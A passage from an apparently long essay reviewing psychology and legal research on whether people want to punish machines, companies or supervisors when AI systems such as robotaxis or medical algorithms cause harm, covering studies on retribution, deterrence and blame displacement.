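This experiment suggests that a target need not understand its punishment, or even know about it. But the trustee did lose real money. A company can lose money too, whereas a driving program owns nothing it could lose. Most voters are bystanders to any given crash, so they probably want retribution less than the victim's family does.

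In some of the games, a computer set how much the trustee returned. The trustee still kept the rest of the money, but the punishers spent less on hidden punishment than when the trustee had chosen to keep the same amount. People may also be more lenient towards a company that profits from a machine's harmful decision than towards a person who makes the same decision. The parallel is loose because the trustees had nothing to do with the computer, while a manufacturer designs and sells its machine.

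Juries, legislatures and regulators decide in groups, and groups may be more practical about punishment than individuals are. In *Third-Party Punishment* (2014), Tan and Xiao had outsiders watch a game in which two players could cooperate or cheat. Groups of outsiders punished more when the penalty could deter cheating than when it could only serve as retribution.

### Penalties that drive a useful product off the market

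The closest parallel to safer AI is an experiment about drug companies. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov (1993) asked people, including a group of judges, to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. A vaccine, like a driverless car, can hurt a few people while protecting many more. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safer product. In another, it would make the company more likely to stop making the product, leaving less-safe products on the market. Most people set the same penalty in both versions, according to *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999).

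In the example with 100 deaths, suppose the family of one of the 50 people killed by the automated system sues the manufacturer. A large fine would lead the manufacturer to withdraw the system, so human drivers would return and 50 more people would die each year. A jury that behaved like most of Baron and Ritov's participants would impose the same fine whether it led the manufacturer to withdraw the system or to improve the brakes.

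But people who want a company fined may still use its product. For example, someone could want a heavy penalty for a vaccine maker and still have their own child vaccinated. The experiment therefore fits the displaced-blame account, in which penalties deter companies rather than customers, better than the unmet-demand account.

It can also be sensible to ignore a company's threat to withdraw. If such threats lowered penalties, every company would make them, and penalties would deter much less. But this argument can't explain why people also did not reduce the penalty when Baron and Ritov told them it would have no effect on anyone's future behaviour, because it was secret and the company was insured and about to close.

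Retribution requires somebody to suffer, and the penalty would hardly have hurt the wrongdoer if the insurer paid and the company closed anyway. So although this looks like pure retribution, people may have been following a simple rule that a serious harm calls for a large penalty, without asking who would bear it. If so, they might accept a formal penalty for an AI system's mistakes even if nobody suffered much from it.

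A similar 1993 study of hazardous waste, by Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, included judges and legislators among its participants. Again, most people did not penalise a company differently when the penalty would lead it to stop making a beneficial product. Participants also preferred making companies clean up their own waste, even if it threatened nobody, to spending the same money on far more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed. They gave up some safety to make the responsible party pay. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that people will accept more harm for the sake of accountability.

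Schkade and colleagues wanted to know whether people punish companies the way economists recommend. Suppose a company causes $200,000 of harm in each case but has to pay in only one case out of five. To make it bear the full cost, a court must charge it five times the harm, or $1 million, in the case where it pays. Compensation makes up $200,000 of this, and punitive damages make up the other $800,000. In general, punitive damages should equal L/p − L, where L is the loss and p is the chance that the company has to pay.

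The researchers gave three injury cases to 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who were eligible for jury service. In one case, a child had swallowed pills from a bottle whose cap was falsely labelled childproof. In the others, a hospital had ignored complaints about a hasty surgeon, and a car parts maker had ignored warnings about its steering system. In each case, the jury had already awarded the victim $200,000 in compensation. Participants read how often companies had to pay in such situations, then decided how much more the company should pay.

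| Chance that the company has to pay | Punitive damages needed for deterrence | Average punitive damages awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |

The awards hardly changed, and the small differences were in the wrong direction. Exxon paid for this study, and large companies benefit from evidence that juries set damages badly. But the result matches what Carlsmith and colleagues found about crimes that are hard to detect.

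Participants might have ignored the odds because they did not understand why the odds mattered. The researchers therefore tested 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach this theory. The students read about an employer whose extremely reckless safety practices had severely injured a worker. A jury had awarded punitive damages, but the judge cancelled them because the worker had been certain to claim compensation. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge. In a separate question, 75% opposed higher penalties for tax offences in a state with fewer tax inspectors.

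The judge's reasoning would apply to most robotaxi crashes. The cars record what they do, and the company can hardly hide its involvement, so p is close to 1 and the formula gives almost no punitive damages. If the public agrees with the Chicago students, it will not accept compensation alone from a reckless company. The study is weaker evidence about companies that took reasonable care, because every defendant in it had behaved badly.

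People can consider consequences when someone points them out. In a later study by Baron and Ritov, which Twardawski and colleagues describe, people generally ignored the chance of detection unless the researchers told them to consider the harm that ignoring it could do. Telling jurors plainly that a fine would take a life-saving product off the market may therefore have some effect, although the vaccine study suggests that merely mentioning this is not enough.

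### Whether the offender must understand

If punishment is a message, it fails when the offender cannot understand it. Adam Smith wrote that revenge usually aims to make the offender recognise the wrong, and is imperfect if it doesn't. The German psychologist Mario Gollwitzer has tested this idea against the simpler one that people just want the offender to suffer. The experiments tricked students into thinking that a fellow student had treated them unfairly, as Jarrett (2011) explains in *What makes revenge sweet?*

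Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) varied whether the offender suffered through the victim's revenge or through bad luck, and whether the offender understood why. They measured how quickly people recognised words related to aggression, rather than relying on how people said they felt. Such words come to mind less readily once an aggressive goal has been achieved. Revenge seemed to achieve its goal when the offender showed that they understood the reason for it.

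*What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* reports three further experiments by Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, which measured satisfaction and the feeling that everyone had got what they deserved. The experiments gave only weak support to the idea that seeing the offender suffer from bad luck is enough, and much stronger support to the idea that the offender must understand the message of revenge. Gollwitzer's group at LMU in Munich puts that message as "You can't treat me that way." *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* describes research in which people expected punishment to be more satisfying if they would hear back from the offender, and it was.

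These results suggest that punishing a machine would give people little justice satisfaction, the feeling after a punishment that justice has been done. A driving program cannot understand why it is being deleted, and even a fluent apology from a program might not help unless people believed it was sincere. A company's managers, however, can understand why the company is being punished and admit fault in public. If people want the offender to understand what it did wrong, a frank admission from a chief executive may satisfy them more than a large fine that the company pays without comment.

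This is compatible with the results of the game with hidden punishments, because that game measured what people would pay for and Gollwitzer measured how they felt afterwards. People can want to punish someone and then find that it does not satisfy them. They also seem to want to punish targets that understand nothing. In *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014), Goodwin and Benforado asked people about animals that had attacked humans. People thought the animal responsible deserved to die more than a nearly identical animal of the same species. Killing either one would not deter other animals, so deterrence does not explain the difference. Unlike a car, however, an animal can suffer.

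### Whether punishing makes people feel better

Punishment may disappoint people even when the offender is human. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) had students play a group investment game in which one player urged the others to contribute but then kept their own money. Students who could punish this player felt worse afterwards than those who could not, although people expected punishment to make them feel better. Punishing seems to have kept students thinking about the offender.

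Other results are more mixed. In experiments by the psychologists Eder and Mitschke, people who sought revenge felt more positive after taking it, but they felt even better when nobody was punished, according to the German science news service idw.

If punishment does so little for people's mood, a robotaxi crash with no culprit might leave the public no unhappier than one with a culprit. But people act on what they expect to feel, and those who never get to punish won't learn that it disappoints. People may also punish for reasons other than pleasure. Gollwitzer and Bushman found that people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood, according to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* People might therefore still want justice after learning that punishment does not feel good.

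### What punishment does for the punisher

Some psychologists think that the wish for retribution exists because it has useful effects, even if people do not have those effects in mind. Fiery Cushman, for example, has argued that punishment teaches other people how to behave. Similarly, people eat because they are hungry, not because they have calculated how much energy they need. On this view, the wish for retribution is real, but it should respond to signs that punishment would be useful.

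Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw someone mistreat a stranger tended to infer that this person would mistreat them too, and punished accordingly. When they had direct information about how the person treated them, they relied on that instead. They seemed to be protecting themselves more than defending a moral rule. After a robotaxi kills a stranger, someone with this concern would mainly want to know whether the next one will kill them. A passenger who has taken a hundred safe trips has direct evidence about this, and may be less punitive than someone who has only read about the crash.

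People may also respond to an offence by trying to repair the relationship. In surveys in two countries, Petersen and colleagues (2012) found that the seriousness of a crime determined how strongly people wanted to react, but the offender's value as an associate determined whether they wanted punishment or reparation. If this extends to companies, people who find robotaxis useful should be more willing than others to accept repairs and compensation after a death instead of demanding punishment.

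*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) reports that retributive feelings vary with concerns about both deterrence and compensation, in a Western sample as well as in a small-scale society. This makes it more plausible that paying victims could reduce the demand for punishment, though the effect also depends on what people mean by retribution. *Retribution as Revenge and Retribution as Just Deserts* (Gerber and Jackson, 2013) distinguishes the desire to make an offender suffer from the desire to restore justice through proportional compensation. Because a company cannot feel pain, it could satisfy only the second desire.

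For serious crimes, though, most people want more than amends. Gromet and Darley, in *Restoration and Retribution*, asked people to choose how the justice system should handle crimes of different severity. One option was a purely restorative procedure, which tries to repair the harm and has no power to punish. Danaher's review notes that people accepted it for Halloween mischief but not for attempted rape or murder, for which they wanted prison to be possible. They gave shorter sentences, however, to offenders who had successfully completed a restorative procedure. A road death is as grave in its outcome as these crimes, but it involves no comparable wrong if the manufacturer took reasonable care.

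## Whether people want to punish machines, and whether it satisfies them

Danaher's retribution gap would close if people could take out their anger on the machine. If a robotaxi killed somebody, a court could order the police to crush the car, and the public could go on using the others. This would work only if people wanted to punish machines and felt afterwards that justice had been done. Psychologists have often studied whether people blame machines, but Ungless and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had paid too little attention to whether this blame makes people want to punish, and to which punishments would satisfy the public.

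### How much people want to punish a machine

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 American residents a short account of an offence in medicine or in war. Depending on the version, the offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under human supervision or alone. Participants rated how responsible the offender was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of its actions, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. A second survey, of a representative sample of 244 people, gave similar results.

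| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines, but much less than they wanted to punish humans. They made almost no distinction between programs and robots, although a court can physically destroy a robot. They wanted slightly more punishment for offenders that acted alone than for supervised ones.

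Opinions were divided, so the average of 1.42 doesn't mean that most people shared a mild wish to punish. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied, was 1.28. It would have been only about 1.12 if participants had split evenly between the four answers, so many must have chosen 0 or 3. Lima and colleagues confirm that a significant number wanted no punishment at all. Apparently some people find it absurd to punish a machine and others want to punish it as severely as a human.

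The order of the questions may have exaggerated the difference between machines and humans. Participants who judged a machine first had to say whether punishing machines would achieve anything, which may have made the punishment seem pointless. Those who judged a human went straight to the case. In addition, the cases were offences, and people may be more lenient about a crash that happens even though everyone took reasonable care.

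### Retribution or repair

The earlier questions about machines used a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative number means that people disagreed on average.

| Statement about machines | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Punishing them would achieve retribution | −0.89 |
| Punishing them would deter future offences | −0.75 |
| They can learn from their wrongdoing | +0.55 |
| They should be able to hold assets | −0.96 |
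| They should have some physical independence | −0.55 |

Many participants wanted to punish machines even though they thought it would achieve neither retribution nor deterrence. They also did not want machines to have property or freedom, but a court can't fine a program that owns nothing or take away a robot's freedom if it has none.

The wish to punish a machine does not seem to be a wish for someone to repair it. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may mainly want reform, which was the only purpose that participants thought punishment could serve. If so, we would expect participants who thought that machines could learn from their mistakes to want more punishment, but they did not (the correlation was −0.02). Those who thought that punishment would deter machines did want more of it (0.34), and so did those who thought it would achieve retribution (0.28).

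The wish to punish a machine isn't necessarily retributive. A correlation of 0.28 means that people's views about retribution account for only about 8% of the variation in how much they wanted to punish. But the low average for retribution doesn't rule out a retributive motive, because somebody can want a machine to suffer while doubting that it can. Participants may also have followed the rule that a serious harm calls for a penalty, as people may have done in Baron and Ritov's vaccine study. Lima and colleagues add that people might see punishing a machine as a way to teach humans that an act is wrong.

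To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to vary the facts of the case, as Carlsmith and colleagues did with embezzlers. They could tell half of the participants that engineers had already corrected the fault. If those participants still wanted as much punishment as the others, a wish to have the machine repaired could not explain why. So far, we know that many people want to do something to a machine that they are willing to call punishment, but we have only weak evidence that they want the machine to get what it deserves.

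### What people think a machine knows

Retributive blame normally requires a guilty mind, and Lima's participants thought that machines were barely aware of what they were doing. But people will accept that a machine knew what it was doing if they read a story in which it did. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who used a new fertiliser on a potato farm. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. In some versions the season was dry and many local people became seriously ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody became ill.

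Participants thought it much worse to use the fertiliser knowingly, but they judged the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it. They also blamed all three to a similar degree, and were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human did. To test whether people meant this only figuratively, as when someone says a thermostat "knows" the room is cold, Stuart and Kneer offered weaker descriptions, such as that the robot merely had information about the pollution, but participants still said that it knew.

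News coverage of a crash could therefore affect how much people want to punish the car. Suppose the car's records show that it detected a pedestrian two seconds before it hit her. If a newspaper writes that the car saw her and kept going, readers may judge the car much as they would judge a driver who did the same. If the newspaper describes a sensor fault, they may see nothing to punish. The name matters too, since people blame an "autonomous robot" more than a "machine" for the same accident.

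But people were less willing to blame the robot when the pollution made people ill than when it did no damage. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may sense that blaming a robot for real harm risks letting the responsible humans escape blame.

### The same act by a human and a machine

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments in which 5,904 Americans each read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing. People judged machines mainly by how much harm they caused, but judged humans by their intentions as well. They tended to think that a human had either fully intended the harm or not intended it at all, and put machines somewhere in between. They could therefore completely excuse a human, but not a machine, for a clear accident, as they did in the scenario about self-driving cars.

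The unmet-demand account fits the example with 100 deaths only if people excuse ordinary human mistakes but not machine mistakes.

People judged machines more harshly than humans for physical harm, but less harshly for unfairness. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2023) also found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by gender in hiring than when a human did, because they were less likely to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. People also want to punish a discriminating algorithm less than a discriminating human because they think it has less free will, though they want to punish it more if it seems humanlike. We therefore can't use reactions to biased software to predict how people will react to road deaths.

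People may also expect machines to minimise deaths, in which case they should welcome a system that halves road deaths. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it so that it kills only one. People blamed the repairman if he diverted the train and the robot if it didn't. But when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in how people judged the man and the robot, and it could have been due to chance. They found a larger difference in a further experiment, in which the person on the side track was related to whoever controlled the switch.

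People can judge a machine harshly on moral grounds without wanting to punish it. Also, no participant saw both versions of a scenario, but a voter deciding whether to allow robotaxis can compare them directly with human drivers, and may judge the machines less harshly after seeing both safety records.

### Punishing a machine in practice

People can say in a survey that a robot deserves punishment without giving anything up. In *Emotional Responses to Computers* (2004), Ferdig and Mishra used a game in which punishing the other player costs money. One player proposes how to share a sum, and the other accepts or refuses the offer. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing a low offer means giving up money to punish the player who made it. Ferdig and Mishra found that people reacted with anger and spite to unfair treatment by a computer.

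It isn't clear that anger makes people refuse. In a later version of the game, people again refused more of the computer's offers as the offers became less fair, but their bodily responses showed no sign of a matching emotion. They may simply have refused to go along with an unfair split.

It also isn't clear whom people are punishing, since a computer has no use for money. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and finds that they differ drastically in what happens to the machine's winnings and in what participants know about this. It also reports an experiment in which 1,198 people were more inclined to return a machine's favours when a human received the machine's earnings. Some people who seem to punish a computer may therefore be thinking of whoever stands to gain, which after a robotaxi crash would be the company.

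Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) found in *When your boss is a robot* that workers were more likely to retaliate against a robot supervisor by switching it off if it seemed more human. But meeting a robot can make people gentler. In online experiments, some people were willing to punish a robot that had admitted doing wrong, whereas participants in a laboratory version wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Surveys may therefore overstate how much people would want to punish a machine they had met. This matters less for robotaxis, because most voters will only read about a crash.

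### Whether punishing a machine feels like justice

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (Eng and Yam, 2026) measured how people feel after punishing a machine. In a pilot study, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the first main study, people who punished a machine were less satisfied that justice had been done than people who punished a human. The second and third studies reproduced only some of these findings. Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine restores a sense of justice less consistently than punishing a human.

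According to Yam's curriculum vitae (2026), the paper is a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected the data. This format makes it harder to leave out disappointing results, so the paper's mixed findings may be more informative than consistently positive results from an ordinary paper. The research may be older than the paper's date suggests, since Eng's curriculum vitae (2023) shows that Eng and Yam had submitted a paper on machine morality and punishment to the same journal by May 2023.

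Eng and Yam's fourth study tested two possible reasons for the lower satisfaction. One is that punishment communicates a message to the offender, which a machine can't understand. The other is that punishment is retribution, and a machine can't suffer. Gollwitzer's experiments on revenge support the first reason, at least for human offenders, because people were most satisfied when the offender understood the reason for the punishment.

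The difference between the two reasons matters in practice, because a chief executive's admission of fault could make up for a machine's lack of understanding but not for its inability to suffer.

Comparing the punishment of machines with the punishment of humans can't establish whether punishing a machine is more satisfying than doing nothing. A victim's family might feel that crushing a robotaxi by court order was only half justice, but still prefer it to seeing the car back on the road. They might also be just as content with a software correction. A study would need to compare people who punished a machine with people who watched engineers repair it and people who saw no response.

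### Whether the anger moves to somebody else

If punishing a machine leaves people dissatisfied, they may turn on someone who did nothing wrong, which would be an extreme form of the scapegoating that Danaher fears. In a supplementary study, Eng and Yam examined whether people would direct their aggression at innocent human bystanders.

Some evidence suggests that unfair treatment by an AI can instead make people less willing to punish wrongdoing. Zhang (2024) describes an experiment in which 499 people received an unfair share of money from either an AI or a human, and then made a decision that affected other people. Those treated unfairly by the AI were less likely to act for others' benefit, for example by punishing a human who did wrong. They had blamed the AI less than other participants blamed the human, and this seems to have weakened their wish to punish injustice at all. Zhang calls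 the effect "AI-induced indifference".

Indifference to unfair treatment by a machine would count against the unmet-demand account, because indifferent people have no unsatisfied demand for punishment that could turn them against the technology. But an unfair share of money is a small loss, and unfairness is the kind of wrong for which people judge machines leniently. The relatives of someone killed by a robotaxi are unlikely to react the same way.

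### From the wish to punish to lower acceptance

The unmet-demand account assumes that many people want to punish someone after a machine causes harm, and Lima's survey supports this. The survey also shows that people doubt a machine is a fitting target, a point that until then mainly philosophers had made. Eng and Yam found some evidence that people are left dissatisfied, though the effect did not appear reliably.

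None of these experiments measured whether dissatisfied people became less willing to use or allow the machine. Lima and colleagues warn that an unfulfilled wish to punish could hinder the adoption of useful systems, and Hidalgo and colleagues worry that people might reject a diagnostic tool that makes fewer errors than doctors. These are plausible concerns rather than findings. Someone could want a robotaxi punished, feel cheated when it isn't, and still ride in one because it is cheap and safer than driving.

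Most of the evidence is also several years old. The work by Lima, by Stuart and Kneer, and by Hidalgo appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT was released or robotaxis were a common sight in any city, so participants mostly had to imagine the machines they were judging. Familiarity could have changed their answers in either direction. Someone who talks to a fluent chatbot every day may find it easier to believe that a machine knows what it is doing, and so be more willing to punish it, while a regular robotaxi passenger may come to see the car as an appliance and be less willing to punish it.

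If people can punish someone else, it may also matter little that a machine is an unsatisfying target. Lima's participants also wanted to punish the people and firms connected with the machine, including its supervisor and manufacturer. Lima and colleagues ask whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish the machine. If it did, the unmet-demand account would apply only to deaths for which people could find no person or company to blame.

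## Who is blamed when a machine is involved

Kneer and Christen used their version of Sparrow's bombing scenario to test whether people hold the humans around a machine responsible, as the displaced-blame account predicts. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions.

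Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot much less morally responsible than the human pilot (by 0.89 standard deviations), but they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI (by 0.65). When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the two versions in any of the three countries.

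The responsibility that people no longer assigned to the pilot seems to have gone to the general. The experiment can't quite establish this, because it was large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in the pair's average rating but could easily have missed a small one. Participants also didn't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so they could have given both pilot and general the highest rating. They still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

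The AI pilot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow expected people to balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen take the high ratings as a sign of strong retributive inclinations, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment. The two often go together, as they did in the 2021 survey by Lima, Cha and colleagues, where people gave machines nearly the same average rating for each. But in an experiment reported in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people held selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice rather than a human's, yet did not punish them more. People might likewise hold General Smith more responsible for sending an AI without wanting him to serve a longer sentence.

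### Whether using a machine reduces punishment

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, measured punishment in money. Each of 149 participants at a German university solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate. About half could delegate to a fellow participant, and the rest to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants. The participant whose pay was at stake could reward or punish the decision-maker by adding or deducting up to €4, and set the amount in advance for each possible choice and result.

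| Average change to the decision-maker's earnings | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person, good result | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Could delegate to a person, bad result | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Could delegate to an algorithm, good result | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Could delegate to an algorithm, bad result | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

After a bad result, people who delegated to the algorithm were treated significantly better than people who relied on their own answers. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help decision-makers avoid punishment, and they worry that companies will take advantage of this.

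The evidence for this is weak. On average, participants gave money even after a bad result, so "avoiding punishment" mostly meant getting a larger reward. People who delegated to the algorithm also got almost as much extra after a good result, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants may have been more generous to anyone who used the algorithm, whatever the result. Feier and colleagues also tested the two groups separately. Based on their published figures, the gap between the effects of delegating to an algorithm and to a person would arise by chance about one time in five.

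If the effect is real, it seems to conflict with the story about the general, whom people held more responsible for sending a machine than for sending a person. The kind of harm may explain the difference. A human pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers makes a wicked choice of his own, which takes some responsibility off the general. Someone who relies on another person to solve a puzzle has no such excuse, because a wrong answer isn't a wicked choice. A robotaxi misreading a shadow is more like a wrong answer than the bombing, so a company might be treated slightly more leniently after replacing its drivers with software. But the company would also profit from the change, while the participants who delegated had nothing to gain from the puzzle itself.

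Participants did not seem to use the algorithm to escape punishment. They delegated to it 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate, whether to a person or the algorithm.

### Cars that a person and a machine drive together

In many cars, a person and a machine share the driving. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 779 Americans about crashes involving different kinds of car in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). In one story, the car is heading for a pedestrian and could safely swerve, but it stays on course and the pedestrian dies. If the car has two drivers, both make a mistake, because the main driver fails to swerve and the backup driver fails to step in.

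Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the person in the car was to blame for the death and how much that person had caused it. They gave the same two ratings for either the car or its manufacturer. The table shows the average of the blame and cause ratings.

| Who was driving | Person in the car | Car or manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 76 | 36 |
| A person, with a machine as backup | 73 | 49 |
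| A machine, with a person as backup | 70 | 60 |
| A machine alone | 33 | 76 |

People blamed a machine that drove alone as much as a person who drove alone. When the two shared the driving, people blamed the machine much less but the person only slightly less. In another study, with 786 participants, Awad and colleagues described a car with two machine drivers, and the average blame rating for each was about 68. A machine that made the same mistake alongside a human was rated only 53 to 57. Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so the machine's lower rating was not because they considered it a poor driver.

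Participants showed the machine this leniency only when the person had also made a mistake. In a different story, the main driver was safely on course until the backup driver swerved and killed a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup driver, and they blamed a machine in that role about as much as a human.

*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the published version of the research had almost 5,000 respondents and found the same pattern. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to blame carmakers too little, so regulators might have to set safety standards themselves. On this evidence, the danger with shared driving is that people will be too forgiving of the technology, whereas the unmet-demand account predicts that they will be too hostile to it.

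People may blame the driver even when they know the driver could have done little. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment by Beckers and colleagues on cars that drive themselves while a person supervises. Participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash, although they recognised that supervising had made the driver less able to avoid it. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Participants may have thought that anyone who agrees to supervise a car has a duty to stay alert, however hard that is.

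### Why other experiments find harsher blame for machines

Other researchers have found that people blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people and then another 317 read about mistakes that led to crashes, made by either a human driver or an automated car. The situations were simple, complex (usually harder for a human) or novel (which can be harder for a machine). For example, a human may react too slowly when a drunk pedestrian jumps into the road, while a machine may struggle if the only way past a stationary vehicle is to cross the centre line illegally.

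People assigned less blame when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Overall, people blamed the machine slightly more than the human. Those who read about machines were also more likely to have expected a mistake, so the extra blame did not come from expecting machines to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but did not test this directly. People who trusted automated cars more blamed them slightly more, which fits that explanation.

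The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes a study of cars in which a person supervises an automated system. Researchers led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University compared people's reactions to crashes caused by the system and crashes caused by the person. When the system caused the crash, participants assigned more blame to it and its manufacturer, and wanted the victim to receive more compensation. They also thought the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and colleagues attribute these reactions to stronger negative feelings about crashes that machines cause.

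*Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) presents dilemmas in which a crash is unavoidable and the driver must sacrifice either the person in the car or one or more pedestrians. People thought either choice was easier to justify when a human driver made it than when an automated car did. Giving the car a name, Alina, and describing it as if it had a mind reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Awad and colleagues gave 973 participants similar dilemmas and found no difference between human and machine drivers when the two shared control.

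Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in who had control. The automated cars in the experiments by Franklin and by Mayer had no human supervisor to share the blame. Liu's cars had a supervisor, but participants learned that the automated system had caused the crash. Awad and colleagues found leniency towards the machine only when a person had also made a mistake. After a real crash, investigators may take months to establish who made which mistake. If a person was at the wheel, reporters and prosecutors can usually find something that person should have done.

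The researchers also asked different questions. Awad and colleagues combined blame with causal responsibility, Mayer and colleagues asked whether a choice was morally justifiable, and Liu's team asked about compensation and acceptability as well as blame. A person could find a crash caused by software less acceptable than one caused by a human and still think the supervisor should have braked. Crash severity explains less of the disagreement, since Liu's team found the same pattern for injuries and deaths.

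The findings still conflict on machines that drive alone. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed such a machine about as much as a lone human driver, while Franklin and colleagues found that they blamed it slightly more. The safest conclusion is that people do not excuse a machine that has no human partner.

### Explanations, lawsuits and the people behind the software

Scholars have proposed that AI systems should explain their decisions so that people can hold the humans behind them responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested whether explanations affect blame in three studies with a total of 1,153 Americans. In one story, a woman named Taylor goes to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm. An AI system classes her as non-critical, so she waits eight hours. In one version a doctor then prescribes medication,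 and in another she has a heart attack and dies. The system either gives no reason for its decision, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites her being a woman.

A simple explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the hospital. The sexist explanation made them blame the developer much more and the hospital somewhat more, but hardly changed how much they blamed the system. Taylor's death increased blame for all three, most of all for the hospital. So people did not need an explanation to blame someone, and an explanation redirected their blame only when it revealed something unfair.

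Participants also gave reasons for how much they had blamed the system. Those who thought a machine could be at fault blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, and did not excuse the humans. Those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine gave it almost no blame, but didn't blame the humans any more. Only participants who stressed that people had programmed the system blamed it less and its developer more. This is a correlation, and people may have made up reasons to fit ratings they had already given. Still, it is evidence against a simple version of the displaced-blame account, in which any blame withheld from a machine must go to someone else. The ratings in Awad's experiment also suggest that the total amount of blame is not fixed. The person and the car or manufacturer together got 108 points when the machine drove alone, but 130 when a person supervised it.

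People also seem willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decisions. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions, run for the American research organisation RAND. Respondents thought algorithms were less fair, less transparent and more prone to error than humans who made identical decisions, though not consistently more biased. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over a bad decision if an algorithm had made it.

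This result seems to conflict with the "AI-induced indifference" that Zhang found after unfair treatment by an AI. This may be because Zhang measured whether people would punish wrongs against others, while someone who loses a job has a personal reason to act. But a person might sue only to get their job or benefits back, without wanting the employer to suffer.

In 2023, relatives of dead patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict, the main example in Killoran and Park's *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026). The families allege that the algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

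The families sued the company and did not dwell on whether software can be guilty. Under the company's defence, its human reviewers are responsible for the decisions. If a court accepted that defence, people might start to blame the reviewers instead, even those who had followed the algorithm closely.

Killoran and Park think that an AI system can't be responsible, but that the public's reasons for blaming it can help investigators. For example, if patients complain that they couldn't get a decision changed, the institution has probably given the software too much authority. If they complain that they don't understand the decision, the software's makers may not have made it clear enough. On this view, blaming a machine can be a first step towards finding a person or firm that deserves the blame. Killoran and Park draw on earlier research for these categories of complaint, but present no experiment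 showing that investigators who used them would find the right culprit more often.

### The prosecution of human drivers

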